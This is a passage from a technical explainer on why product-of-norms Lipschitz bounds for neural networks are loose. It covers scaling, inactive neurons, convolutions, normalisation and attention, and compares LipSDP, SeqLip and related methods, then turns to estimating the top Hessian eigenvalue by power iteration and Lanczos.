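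If every singular value except the largest is negligible, then each activation layer makes the product bound too large by a factor of at least π. For five layers with four activation layers between them, the factor is at least about 97. The guaranteed reduction shrinks quickly as the other singular values grow relative to the largest. If the second singular value is a tenth of the largest in every layer, Scaman and Virmaux's formula guarantees that the bound can be multiplied by 0.54 per activation layer, instead of 0.32. If that ratio is above about 0.41, the formula guarantees no reduction.

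Trained networks are further from this ideal because, as Luo and colleagues note, the singular vectors of different layers are not independent. SeqLip, which accounts for misalignment between neighbouring layers, lowered the product bound of the trained ten-layer network by a factor of 8, compared with the ideal factor of π⁹, or about 30,000, for nine activation layers.

Taking the norm of the matrix product, ‖W_K ⋯ W₁‖₂, would account for all misalignment, but the result is not an upper bound on a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant. In the earlier |x| and x − 1 examples, the matrix products are 0 and 2, but both networks have a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Heindl and colleagues, 2023) proves that with one hidden layer, a ReLU network's constant is at least half the norm of the matrix product but can exceed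 that norm by any factor. With two hidden layers, the constant can be zero even when the matrix product is not.

### Compounding with depth

The product bound multiplies the overestimates from each layer. If each layer contributes a factor of c, the bound is too large by a factor of c^K after K layers.

| Overestimate per layer | 10 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58 | 6.4 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
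| 7 | 2.8 × 10⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁴² |

The product can therefore be far too large even when no single layer contributes a large error. The gap in Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network corresponds to a factor of only 2.2 at each of the nine activation layers. A gap of 40 orders of magnitude, like the one Khromov and Singh found in an image classifier, would require a factor of only 6.3 per layer over 50 layers.

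*Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives an example in which the true Lipschitz constant is known. Its ReLU networks approximate x² by subtracting finer and finer zigzag functions from x, and adding layers improves the approximation. The slope of the approximation between 0 and 1 stays below 2 at any depth. For one choice of weights, all the upper bounds compared grew exponentially with depth except one, which grew linearly.

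### Inactive neurons

A ReLU whose input is never positive passes nothing on, whatever its weights. Kuang and colleagues give the example

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

The product bound is 1000 × 1000 = 10⁶. But y is never negative, so −1000y is never positive. Therefore z is 0 for every x, and the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

Often a neuron is inactive only because of the values that earlier layers can produce. Consider 10⁶ × ReLU(1 − ReLU(t)), where t is the output of an earlier part of the network. Its slope in t is −10⁶ between 0 and 1 and 0 everywhere else. These neurons contribute nothing to the Lipschitz constant if t always stays above 1, but they can multiply it by a million if t can fall to 0.9. An estimator needs the range of t to distinguish these cases, and computing that range exactly is itself a hard problem in a deep network.

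### Slopes and biases that decide whether neurons cancel

The contributions of neurons in the same layer can also partly cancel. The network ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x), adapted from an example by Kuang and colleagues, has two hidden neurons and no biases. Its weight matrices have norms √10 and √2, so the product bound is about 4.47. The true Lipschitz constant is 2, because the slope is 0 when x < 0 and 3 − 1 = 2 when x > 0.

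The product bound is too large partly because it ignores the sign of the slopes. It uses only the fact that each activation function's slope is at most 1 in absolute value. If slopes of −1 were possible, the two terms could add up to 3 + 1 = 4. A ReLU's slope is never negative, so the network's sensitivity is at most 3, which it reaches when the steeper neuron is on and the other is off.

A cheap way to use this fact is to split the ReLU into a linear part and a remainder, ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes this technique, called loop transformation, as a middle way between the product bound and LipSDP. The linear parts combine into ½W₂W₁, and the remainder has a Lipschitz constant of ½, so

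L ≤ ½‖W₂W₁‖₂ + ½‖W₂‖₂‖W₁‖₂.

For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x) this gives 1 + 2.24 = 3.24.

The biases determine whether the network reaches a slope of 3. With a bias of −5 on the second neuron, the network becomes ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x − 5), which has slope 3 between 0 and 5. The product bound is 4.47 either way, because it doesn't depend on the biases.

The overstatement grows with the width of the layer. Kuang and colleagues construct a network that alternately adds and subtracts terms of the form ReLU(x + bᵢ). With 100 such terms, both weight matrices have norm 10, so the product bound is 100. If all the biases are equal, the terms cancel and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, each of the 50 pairs of neurons contributes a slope of size 1, with the same sign, when x is between −1 and 1, so the true constant is 50.

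With sine as the activation function, the biases alone can make the product bound exact or infinitely loose. The sum of 100 copies of sin(x) has Lipschitz constant 100, equal to the product bound. Shifting every second copy by π makes neighbouring terms cancel, so the constant drops to 0 while the weights stay the same. Any method that uses only the weights and the range of possible slopes, as LipSDP and ECLipsE do, must give both networks the same bound, which can't be below 100. Kuang and colleagues conclude that the resulting error can grow in proportion to the width of a ReLU or tanh layer, and exponentially with depth.

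### Rescaling single neurons

Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change the product bound without changing the function the network computes. Multiplying a whole layer's weights by a positive α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the product the same because the two factors cancel, but rescaling a single neuron this way usually changes it. For example, a network that computes |x| with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1) has a product bound of 2. Multiplying the first neuron's input weight by 1,000 and dividing its output weight by 1,000 gives input weights (1000, −1) and output weights (0.001, 1). This raises the bound to about 1,000, although the network still computes |x|.

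Kuang and colleagues prove that any ReLU network has equivalent versions with arbitrarily large product bounds. The 2 × 2 example above is a case of this, because dividing the first neuron's input weights by 10, multiplying the second's by 10, and adjusting the output weights to compensate turns both matrices into the identity.

The same freedom can lower the bound. For any diagonal matrices S₁, …, S_{K−1} with positive entries,

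L ≤ ‖W_K S_{K−1}‖₂ ‖S_{K−1}⁻¹ W_{K−1} S_{K−2}‖₂ ⋯ ‖S₁⁻¹ W₁‖₂,

and one can search for the matrices that make the right-hand side smallest. Every choice gives a valid upper bound, so the search may stop at any point. The formula also covers tanh and other activation functions with slopes of at most 1 in size, although rescaling a tanh network's weights would change its function. The slopes enter the Jacobian through a diagonal matrix D, and because diagonal matrices commute, S⁻¹DS equals D.

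For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x), the best scaling lowers the bound from 4.47 to 4. Scaling can't lower it further because the formula doesn't use the signs of the slopes.

Kuang and colleagues measured the effect of scaling on an MNIST digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They trained it by stochastic gradient descent with momentum until its test accuracy was at least 97%. They then searched over its 200 scales with a standard optimiser and ran ECLipsE for comparison.

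| Method | Lipschitz upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | – |
| Product bound with optimised scales | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Optimising the scales achieved 54% of ECLipsE's reduction in the bound in about a tenth of the time. It lowered the bound by a factor of 1.22, compared with 1.50 for ECLipsE, which is slightly less than half of ECLipsE's reduction on a logarithmic scale. Kuang and colleagues also report that the gap between the two methods almost disappears in some other cases, such as after training with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

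Much of the advantage of semidefinite methods on this network therefore comes from correcting an arbitrary choice of scale, which a much simpler calculation can also correct. LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron gives the same bound however the neurons are scaled. With one multiplier per layer, the bound depends on the scaling, and in the 2 × 2 example it is 50 instead of 1. The remaining improvement, from 21.94 to 17.88, must come from information that scaling doesn't use, such as the fact that ReLU slopes are never negative.

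The experiment covers a single shallow network, and ECLipsE improved on the network's product bound by a factor of only 1.5. The experiment doesn't show how much scaling contributes in deep networks, where the product bound can be thousands of times too large.

### What the tighter methods remove

The table below lists four upper bounds for the small networks from this section. LipSDP uses one multiplier per neuron here, and ECLipsE gives the same values.

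| Network | Product bound | With best scales | SeqLip | LipSDP | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 example with ReLUs | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| \|x\| with one neuron scaled by 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x) | 4.47 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 alternating ReLUs, biases 1 and −1 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 alternating ReLUs, equal biases | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
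| ReLU(−1000 ReLU(1000x)) | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 0 |

SeqLip and LipSDP agree on these networks because most of them have only two layers, where SeqLip doesn't have to cut a weight matrix. In deeper networks, SeqLip accounts for misalignment only within each block, and its bound again depends on the scaling. For example, in a three-layer network whose weight matrices are all the 2 × 2 identity, with ReLUs in between, all the bounds are 1. Multiplying one first-layer neuron's input weights by 100 and dividing its output weights by 100 raises the product bound to 100 and the SeqLip bound to 10, but leaves the LipSDP bound at 1.

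LipSDP and ECLipsE track directions through the whole network, so they can also account for misalignment between distant layers. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP gives the tightest upper bounds of any method with a guaranteed polynomial running time.

None of the four bounds in the table accounts for biases or for neurons that never switch on. Accounting for them requires the range of values each neuron can receive, which bound propagation computes. For the network in the last row, it shows that y = ReLU(1000x) is never negative, so the next ReLU is always off and the bound is the correct constant of 0. It also shows that both neurons of ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x) are on whenever x is between ½ and 1½, which gives the correct local constant of 2. Over a large region, however, the computed ranges become too wide to be informative, and only the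 exact methods remove every cause of looseness.

### What is proved for random networks

For networks with random weights, mathematicians have found upper and lower bounds that are far closer together. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with d inputs, one output and H hidden layers of N neurons each. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and a variance of 2/N in the hidden layers and 1 in the output layer. This is a variant of He initialisation, a common starting point for training.

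In a wide network of this kind, the norm of each weight matrix between two hidden layers is close to 2√2, or about 2.8, so each additional hidden layer multiplies the product bound by about 2.8. But a hidden layer changes the length of a typical vector very little. The weight matrix lengthens the vector by a factor of only about √2, because a typical vector is not closely aligned with the direction the matrix stretches most. The ReLUs then set about half of the entries to zero, which shortens the vector by a factor of about √2. The bound therefore overstates the typical stretch by a factor of about 2.8 per layer, made up of a factor of 2 from misalignment and a factor of √2 from inactive neurons.

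This reasoning covers a typical input and direction, while the Lipschitz constant depends on the worst case. Dirksen and colleagues prove that the worst case is not much larger. If all biases are zero and the layers are wide enough, then with high probability the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm lies between two fixed multiples of

√(d ln(eH)).

Going from 1 to 50 hidden layers multiplies this expression by 2.2 and the product bound by about 10²².

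The theorem requires layers far wider than those in practical networks. The width N must be at least a constant times dH⁶ ln(eH), which for 784 inputs and ten hidden layers is 2.6 billion neurons per layer even if the constant is 1. The theorem also applies to networks before training, and training can align layers in ways that random weights do not.

With non-zero biases, the bounds no longer match exactly. The lower bound still holds for any biases, because setting all the biases of a ReLU network to zero never raises its global Lipschitz constant. Far from the origin, the biases become negligible and the network behaves like its zero-bias version. For biases drawn from a fixed symmetric distribution, such as a Gaussian, the upper bound is a multiple of √d(√H + √ln N). With 50 hidden layers of 10¹⁴ neurons, roughly the width the theorem requires for 784 inputs, the expressions for the two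 bounds differ by a factor of about 6, ignoring the unknown constants.

Earlier upper bounds for deep networks were much weaker. Geuchen and colleagues had already shown that the Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer is within fixed multiples of √d, whatever the distribution of the biases. For deeper networks, their upper bound contained a factor of (3√2)^H, or about 4.2 per hidden layer, because their proof bounded the hidden layers by the product of their spectral norms.

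Dirksen and colleagues also bound the gradient at a single input chosen in advance. With high probability, its Euclidean norm lies between two fixed multiples of √d, provided the biases are zero or symmetrically distributed. This requires a width of only a constant times H² ln(eH), or about 12,000 neurons for 50 hidden layers if the constant is 1. In a wide random network with zero biases, the gradient norm at the steepest point therefore exceeds that at an input chosen in advance by a factor of at most a constant times √ln(eH), and the gradient norm at even one sampled input gives a lower bound close to the true Lipschitz constant.

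## How convolutions, residual connections, normalisation and attention change the bound

The product bound extends beyond weight matrices and ReLUs to any component with a finite Lipschitz constant. When a network adds the outputs of two components, their constants add instead of multiplying. Every standard feedforward component except attention has a finite constant, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants.

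### Convolutions

A convolution with k × k filters computes each output pixel from a k × k window of the input. Its weights form a four-dimensional array (output channels, input channels, filter height and filter width), which can be reshaped into a matrix K with one row per output channel. K describes how one window determines one output pixel. The spectral norm of the full convolution, which maps the whole image to the whole output, can be larger than that of K because the windows overlap.

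If the filter moves one pixel at a time, each input pixel lies in at most k² windows. The squared lengths of all the windows then add up to at most k² times the squared length of the image, so

‖K‖₂ ≤ ‖convolution‖₂ ≤ k‖K‖₂.

The first inequality follows from considering an image that is zero outside a single window.

For example, a 3 × 3 filter with all weights equal to 1/9 replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood. The reshaped matrix has norm 1/3. With zeros added around the edges, the convolution has norm 0.998 on a 56 × 56 image and 0.90 on a 7 × 7 image. A filter with a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere leaves the image unchanged, and both norms are 1.

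A product of reshaped norms is therefore not a guaranteed upper bound. Over 16 layers with 3 × 3 filters, it can be too small by a factor of up to 3¹⁶, or 43 million. Multiplying each reshaped norm by the filter width k guarantees an upper bound but may overstate the norm of every layer. Khromov and Singh avoid both problems by computing the norm of the full map. They store its matrix in a sparse format that leaves out the zeros.

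The bound computed for ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, uses a constant of 1 for every pooling layer, but this is not exact. The max-pooling layer takes the largest value in 3 × 3 windows that move two pixels at a time, so one pixel can set the maximum in four windows, and the constant is 2. The last pooling layer averages 49 pixels and has constant 1/7. The product of these two constants is 2/7, which is less than the assumed 1, so the bound remains valid.

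### Residual connections

A residual block computes x + g(x), where g usually consists of two or three layers. If g has Lipschitz constant L, the block's constant is at most 1 + L. This bound is exact for g(x) = x, where the block doubles its input. For g(x) = −x, the bound is still 2, but the block's true constant is 0 because its output is always zero.

With L = 1, a chain of 100 residual blocks has a bound of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Multiplying each g by 1/100 reduces this to 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. With N blocks and a factor of 1/N, the bound stays below e ≈ 2.718 however large N is. Newhouse and colleagues scale the direct path as well, and compute

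(1 − 1/N) x + (1/N) g(x),

which has a constant of at most 1 whenever g does.

Scaling helps only while L stays moderate. If each g has constant 100, the bound for 100 blocks of this second kind is 1.99¹⁰⁰, again close to 10³⁰.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each channel, divides by a standard deviation, multiplies by a learned weight γ and adds a learned constant. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of examples. At test time the network uses stored values, so the operation is linear apart from a constant shift. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) gives its Lipschitz constant as the largest value, over all channels, of

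|γ| / √(variance + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With γ = 1 and the common choice ε = 10⁻⁵, a channel with variance 1 contributes a factor of 1, and a channel with variance 0 contributes 316.

Small weights in the preceding layer often cancel a large batch normalisation factor. Suppose a linear layer receives two independent inputs with variance 1 and multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 0.01. Its outputs have variances of 100 and 0.0001, so batch normalisation multiplies them by 0.1 and 95.3. Multiplying the two layers' separate Lipschitz constants gives a bound of 10 × 95.3 = 953, but together the layers multiply the first input by 1 and the second by 0.953, so their true constant is 1.

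Both layers are linear at test time, so merging them into a single matrix before taking the norm removes this error. Khromov and Singh instead describe batch normalisation as a separate factor, the maximum over channels.

### Measurements on ResNet50

Khromov and Singh trained ResNet50 on ImageNet three times, each for 90 epochs (passes through the data) and from different random starting weights. They computed the upper and lower bounds before training and at ten points during it. The upper bound was about 10²⁷ before training, and the gap between the two bounds grew to about 40 orders of magnitude.

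The factors above can explain the initial value. ResNet50 has 16 residual blocks with three convolutions each. If each convolution has a norm of about 3.6, each block contributes a factor of 1 + 3.6³ ≈ 48, and the 16 blocks together give about 10²⁷. Batch normalisation contributes almost nothing at initialisation if γ and the stored variances start at 1, as they do by default in PyTorch.

The upper bound also became looser during training. Khromov and Singh fitted power laws to the bounds from epoch 60 onwards, with exponents of 7.32 for the upper bound and 0.49 for the lower. Under these fits, the upper bound grows by a factor of about 19 between epochs 60 and 90, and the lower bound by a factor of about 1.2. The upper bound divided by a constant would therefore not track the network's sensitivity, even within a single training run.

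Both bounds use the Euclidean norm and apply to normalised pixels. For pixels scaled from 0 to 1, they would be about 4.4 times larger, because the normalisation divides by standard deviations of about 0.225.

### Layer normalisation

Transformers process sequences of tokens, such as pieces of text or image patches, and represent each token as a vector. Most use layer normalisation, which standardises each vector using its own mean and variance, then scales its entries by learned weights γ and adds a learned shift.

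Near a given token, the slope of layer normalisation is at most the largest |γ| divided by √(variance + ε), as in batch normalisation. But in layer normalisation the variance changes with the input, so a bound for all inputs has to allow for a variance of zero. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) therefore gives an upper bound of max |γ| / √ε. With γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, this is 316 for every layer normalisation, even if every token in practice has a variance near 1 and a slope of at most about 1.

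A transformer with 12 layers usually has at least 24 of these operations. Their worst-case factors multiply to 316²⁴, or about 10⁶⁰.

RMSNorm, a simpler variant, divides each vector by its root-mean-square size without subtracting the mean. Its Lipschitz bound depends on ε in the same way, and ε = 10⁻⁶ gives a factor of 1,000. Without ε, neither operation has a finite Lipschitz constant. For RMSNorm, two vectors on opposite sides of zero can be arbitrarily close while their outputs stay a fixed distance apart.

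LipsFormer is a transformer designed to have a finite Lipschitz constant. According to Luo and colleagues, it replaces layer normalisation with an operation that only centres the vectors, uses cosine similarity in its attention and gives its residual branches adjustable weights. Newhouse and colleagues point out that its official code sets ε to 0 in a normalisation inside the attention layer, which may make a finite bound impossible.

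### Why dot-product attention has no global constant

In a self-attention layer, three weight matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key gives a score. Softmax turns token i's scores into weights that sum to 1, and the output for token i is the weighted average of the values.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no global Lipschitz constant. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. The output for token i is then

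yᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ xⱼ, with weights pᵢⱼ proportional to exp(a xᵢ xⱼ),

where a combines the query and key weights. At xᵢ = 0 all the scores are zero, so yᵢ is the plain average of the n tokens. Differentiating at that point gives

∂yᵢ/∂xᵢ = a × (variance of x₁, …, xₙ) + 1/n.

The variance has no upper limit. For the tokens 0, r and −r with a = 1, the derivative is 1 at r = 1, 67 at r = 10 and 6,667 at r = 100. At r = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 57, because most of the attention weight shifts to the token at 100.

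Attention has no global Lipschitz constant because its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the unlimited length of the sequence, but it happens with only three tokens. The attention scores are products of two inputs, so their slope grows with the size of the inputs, and the attention weights then multiply values that can also be large. The softmax step between them remains bounded. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that its bound of ½ holds in every ℓp norm, a family that includes the Euclidean and maximum norms. In the paper's tests, which perturbed the attention scores of three vision transformers with 86 to 632 million parameters, no measured ratio of softmax output change to score change exceeded ½.

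Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, which replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key and uses the same matrix to compute both. Its Lipschitz constant is finite for any fixed number of tokens n, and their upper bound on it in Euclidean norm grows like √n log n. For 1,000 tokens, 12 attention heads (parallel copies of the operation) of dimension 64, and weight matrices of spectral norm 1, the bound is about 256, however large the inputs are.

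### Attention on bounded inputs

In practice the inputs to attention are not arbitrary, because a normalisation step usually comes before it. RMSNorm with γ = 1 gives every token a Euclidean length of at most √d, where d is the number of entries, so about 27.7 for d = 768. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, studied attention when every token has length at most R. They proved that the Lipschitz constant of one head is then at most

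√3 ‖V‖₂ √(‖A‖₂² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n),

where V is the value matrix and A combines the query and key matrices.

For fixed R, this grows like √n. It does so when many tokens give nearly all their attention weight to the same token. Moving that token by δ moves about n outputs by δ each, so the combined change has Euclidean length about δ√n. By contrast, if all tokens are identical and V is the identity matrix, the local Lipschitz constant is 1 for any n.

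Castin and colleagues also proved a lower bound of √(n − 1)/2 on the constant when V is the identity, which holds at the token sizes and sequence lengths of the language models BERT and GPT-2. Growth proportional to √n is therefore correct in the worst case, but the upper bound can still be far above the true constant. In these models ‖A‖₂R² is at least about 100, so for 1,000 tokens the upper bound is at least about 11,000, while the proven lower bound is about 16. Another upper bound does not depend on n, but it contains the factor exp(2‖A‖₂R²), which is about 10⁸⁷ when ‖A‖₂R² is 100.

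Castin and colleagues fed the models passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset, recorded the inputs to individual attention layers, and computed the Jacobian norm at those inputs by power iteration. In most cases the norm grew roughly like n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, so it about doubled when the text was 16 times longer. Inputs designed to make the norm as large as possible, with one token set apart from a cluster of all the others, made it grow like √n. In pretrained GPT-2, however, the norm could grow faster than √n on real text. Castin and colleagues suggest this is because token vectors in longer passages were also larger after layer normalisation.

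The growth with n depends on the norm. Emadi measures a change by its root-mean-square size in the most affected token. In the case where every token attends to the same one, each output moves by δ, so the largest movement is δ and the ratio is 1 instead of √n. In this norm, Emadi's upper bound for attention contains no n, but converting it to the Euclidean norm can add a factor of √n.

### Upper bounds for whole transformers

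For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh report only Jacobian norms at 50,000 sampled images. They give no upper bound, on the grounds that attention doesn't have one. This is true of attention by itself, but in a transformer that applies layer normalisation before each attention layer, the normalised inputs are bounded, so normalisation and attention together have a finite Lipschitz constant as long as the normalisation's ε is positive.

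Emadi derives such a bound. For each layer, which consists of an attention block and a small feedforward network, the constant is at most

(1 + N × A) × (1 + N × F),

where N, A and F are upper bounds for layer normalisation, attention on normalised inputs, and the feedforward network. Take a transformer with 12 layers, 768 entries per token and 12 heads, in which every weight matrix has spectral norm 1, γ is 1, the shifts are 0 and ε is 10⁻⁵. Emadi's formula then gives N = 316 and A = 2,316, and with F = 1 the bound for one layer is about 2.3 × 10⁸. For all 12 layers it is about 10¹⁰⁰, and layer normalisation accounts for 60 of those 100 orders of magnitude. The bound exists but is useless as a measure of sensitivity.

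When the input is known, its actual attention weights can be used to get a tighter local bound. Emadi multiplies the part of the bound that comes from changes in the attention weights by a number θ between 0 and 1, which measures how evenly a token's attention weights can be split into two groups. θ is 1 if they can be split into two equal halves, and 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36 if one token receives 90% of the weight. Emadi tracked θ early in the training of three language models with 774 million parameters. The average of the largest attention weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174, but θ stayed near 1 for at least half of the sampled tokens in every layer, so the bound became almost no tighter for those tokens.

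*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) instead bounds the spectral norm of the attention Jacobian, and the distribution of the attention weights matters more for that norm. In vision transformers, this distribution strongly affected the local Lipschitz constant, and controlling the distribution with a training penalty substantially lowered the network's constant. The two results are compatible because they concern different norms.

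Another approach is to change the architecture. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) builds transformers with Lipschitz constant 1 by treating each layer as a small step of gradient descent. The largest permitted step for an attention layer depends on the range of its inputs, so the user still has to know that range.

### Transformers trained under a Lipschitz bound

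Newhouse and colleagues tested how well a transformer can perform if training enforces a finite Lipschitz bound throughout. They started from the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. The record-holding model at the time correctly predicted 39.4% of next tokens in internet text after training on 0.7 billion tokens.

They removed layer normalisation and the other operations that keep values from growing, used the scaled residual connections described above, and divided attention scores by d instead of the usual √d. They also replaced the squared ReLU, whose slope is unbounded, with a smooth function rescaled to a maximum slope of 1. After every training step, they adjusted the weight matrices so that no norm exceeded a chosen limit. The norms in this experiment are root-mean-square norms, taken over the most affected token. Without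 the limit on the weights, training the modified network failed.

| Model (145 million weights) | Weight norm limit | Lipschitz upper bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
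| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

Spectral normalisation scales down the whole matrix to meet the limit, while the caps reduce only its largest singular values. With a limit of 1, the Lipschitz bound stayed under 10, but accuracy was little more than half the baseline's. Matching the baseline's accuracy required a limit of 16 and four times as much training text, and the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴.

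The bound grows this fast because errors in two calculations compound. Newhouse and colleagues first compute how large the activations (the values inside the network) could become at each layer, then use these limits to bound each attention block, whose constant depends on the size of its queries, keys and values. With token vectors of size 1, the bound for the first attention block is 16⁴ = 65,536 if the weight limit is 16, and 1 if the weight limit is 1. Later blocks have to allow for larger activations, which raises their bounds further, and the residual scaling of 1/N cannot compensate for constants of this size.

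The largest activation observed in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the network operates far from the worst case. It does suggest that the computed limits on activations are much too high, but small activations don't imply low sensitivity. For example, sin(1,000x) never exceeds 1 but has slopes of up to 1,000. Measuring how steep the network is near real text would require the Jacobian norm.

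A tight bound reduced performance much less on an easier task. A three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare's works reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. Its validation loss was 1.29, lower than the 1.47 of a larger published model, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the larger model may not have been well tuned.

### Why bounds for different architectures cannot be ranked

These bounds do not show that the transformer with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ is more sensitive than ResNet50. The ResNet50 bound applies to Euclidean changes to pixels, while the transformer bound applies to root-mean-square changes to the vectors that represent words. Converting between norms would not show which network is more sensitive, because the conversion factors (for 1,024 tokens, √n is 32) are tiny compared with the looseness of the bounds.

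Even in the same norm and on the same inputs, the looseness of the Lipschitz bound depends on how a network is built. A plain network of 100 linear layers, each of which halves its input, has a bound of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ (about 8 × 10⁻³¹), which equals its true Lipschitz constant. A residual network with 100 blocks x + g(x), where g(x) = −x/2, computes the same function and so is equally sensitive, but each block contributes a factor of 1 + ½ to its bound. The bound is therefore 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, which is 47 orders of magnitude larger than the plain network's.

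The three models in the table with a weight limit of 8 show the same problem within one architecture. They differ only in how training enforced the limit, and their accuracies are within two percentage points of each other, but their bounds span 29 orders of magnitude.

Jacobian norms allow a fairer comparison when they are sampled on the same inputs, in the same norm and units. Khromov and Singh's lower bounds for ResNet50 and the vision transformer come close to this, since both use ImageNet. However, the ResNet50 bound uses 200,000 images and the vision transformer bound uses 50,000, and the maximum norm tends to be larger in a larger sample.

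## How the top Hessian eigenvalue is estimated

A network with a billion weights has a Hessian H with 10¹⁸ entries, which would take up four million terabytes in single precision. The standard algorithms therefore never store H. They find λmax from products Hv with chosen vectors v, and each product has only one entry per weight.

### Multiplying by the Hessian

To compute Hv, the product of the Hessian H and a fixed vector v, the computer differentiates the loss to get its gradient g, takes the dot product g·v, and differentiates that number with respect to the weights. *Taming Curvature* (2026) reports that this takes roughly as much computation as two backward passes, the sweeps through the network that compute gradients in training.

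For the earlier network b·ReLU(ax) with a = 2 and b = 3, the loss on the training example x = 1, y = 5 is ½(ab − 5)², and its gradient is ((ab − 5)b, (ab − 5)a). For v = (1, 0), the dot product g·v is ab² − 5b. Its derivatives with respect to a and b are b² = 9 and 2ab − 5 = 7, so Hv = (9, 7), the first column of the Hessian.

Another way is to compare two gradients a short distance apart:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

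This method needs only ordinary gradients, so it works on systems that split a large model's weights across many processors. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used it on language models with up to 100 billion weights. One Hessian-vector product for a model with 32 billion weights took about nine seconds on eight GPUs.

### Power iteration and Lanczos

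Power iteration works on the Hessian much as it does on a weight matrix. At each step, the open-source toolkit *PyHessian* (2019) uses the curvature v·Hv along a unit vector v as the current estimate of λmax, then replaces v with Hv scaled to length 1.

Each multiplication scales the part of v along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. The part along the second eigenvector shrinks relative to the part along the top one by a factor of ρ = |λ₂|/|λ₁| per step, and the error in the estimate shrinks by a factor of about ρ². In the two-weight example, the eigenvalues are 13.9330 and −0.9330, so ρ is 0.067. With (1, 0) as the starting vector, the first three estimates are 9, 13.9 and 13.9329.

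Power iteration converges much more slowly when the two largest eigenvalues are close in magnitude. Reducing the error in the estimated eigenvector's direction a thousandfold takes 10 steps if the second eigenvalue is 0.5 times the first in magnitude, 66 steps if it is 0.9 times the first, and 688 if it is 0.99 times the first.

The Lanczos algorithm uses the same products but keeps information from all of them. It starts from a random unit vector q₁. At step k it

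1. computes Hqₖ and the number αₖ = qₖ·Hqₖ;
2. subtracts from Hqₖ its parts along qₖ and qₖ₋₁;
3. records the length of the remainder as βₖ₊₁ and scales the remainder to length 1, which gives qₖ₊₁.

After m steps, the α values go on the diagonal of a small m × m matrix and the β values next to the diagonal. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the estimate of λmax. It equals the highest curvature along any combination of the vectors q₁ to qₘ.

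The table compares the two methods on a Hessian with eigenvalues 10, 9 and 1. Both methods start from a vector with equal components along all three eigenvectors.

| Hessian-vector products | Power iteration | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 9.51 | 9.56 |
| 3 | 9.60 | 10 |
| 6 | 9.74 | – |
| 11 | 9.89 | – |
| 21 | 9.99 | – |

When the Hessian has only three eigenvalues, Lanczos finds the top one exactly after three Hessian-vector products. On a real network, Lanczos only approximates it, as power iteration does, but usually needs far fewer steps. Each step takes only slightly longer than a step of power iteration. In Granziol and Juarev's tests, Lanczos added less than 2% to the time spent on the products.

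As with a layer's spectral norm, stopping either method early gives a value that is too low, provided the products are exact.

### Too few iterations and clustered eigenvalues

Gai, Huang and Wu (2026), in *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers*, stop power iteration after at most 15 steps, or sooner if the estimate changes by less than 0.1%. In the example above, this rule would give 9.95 instead of 10.

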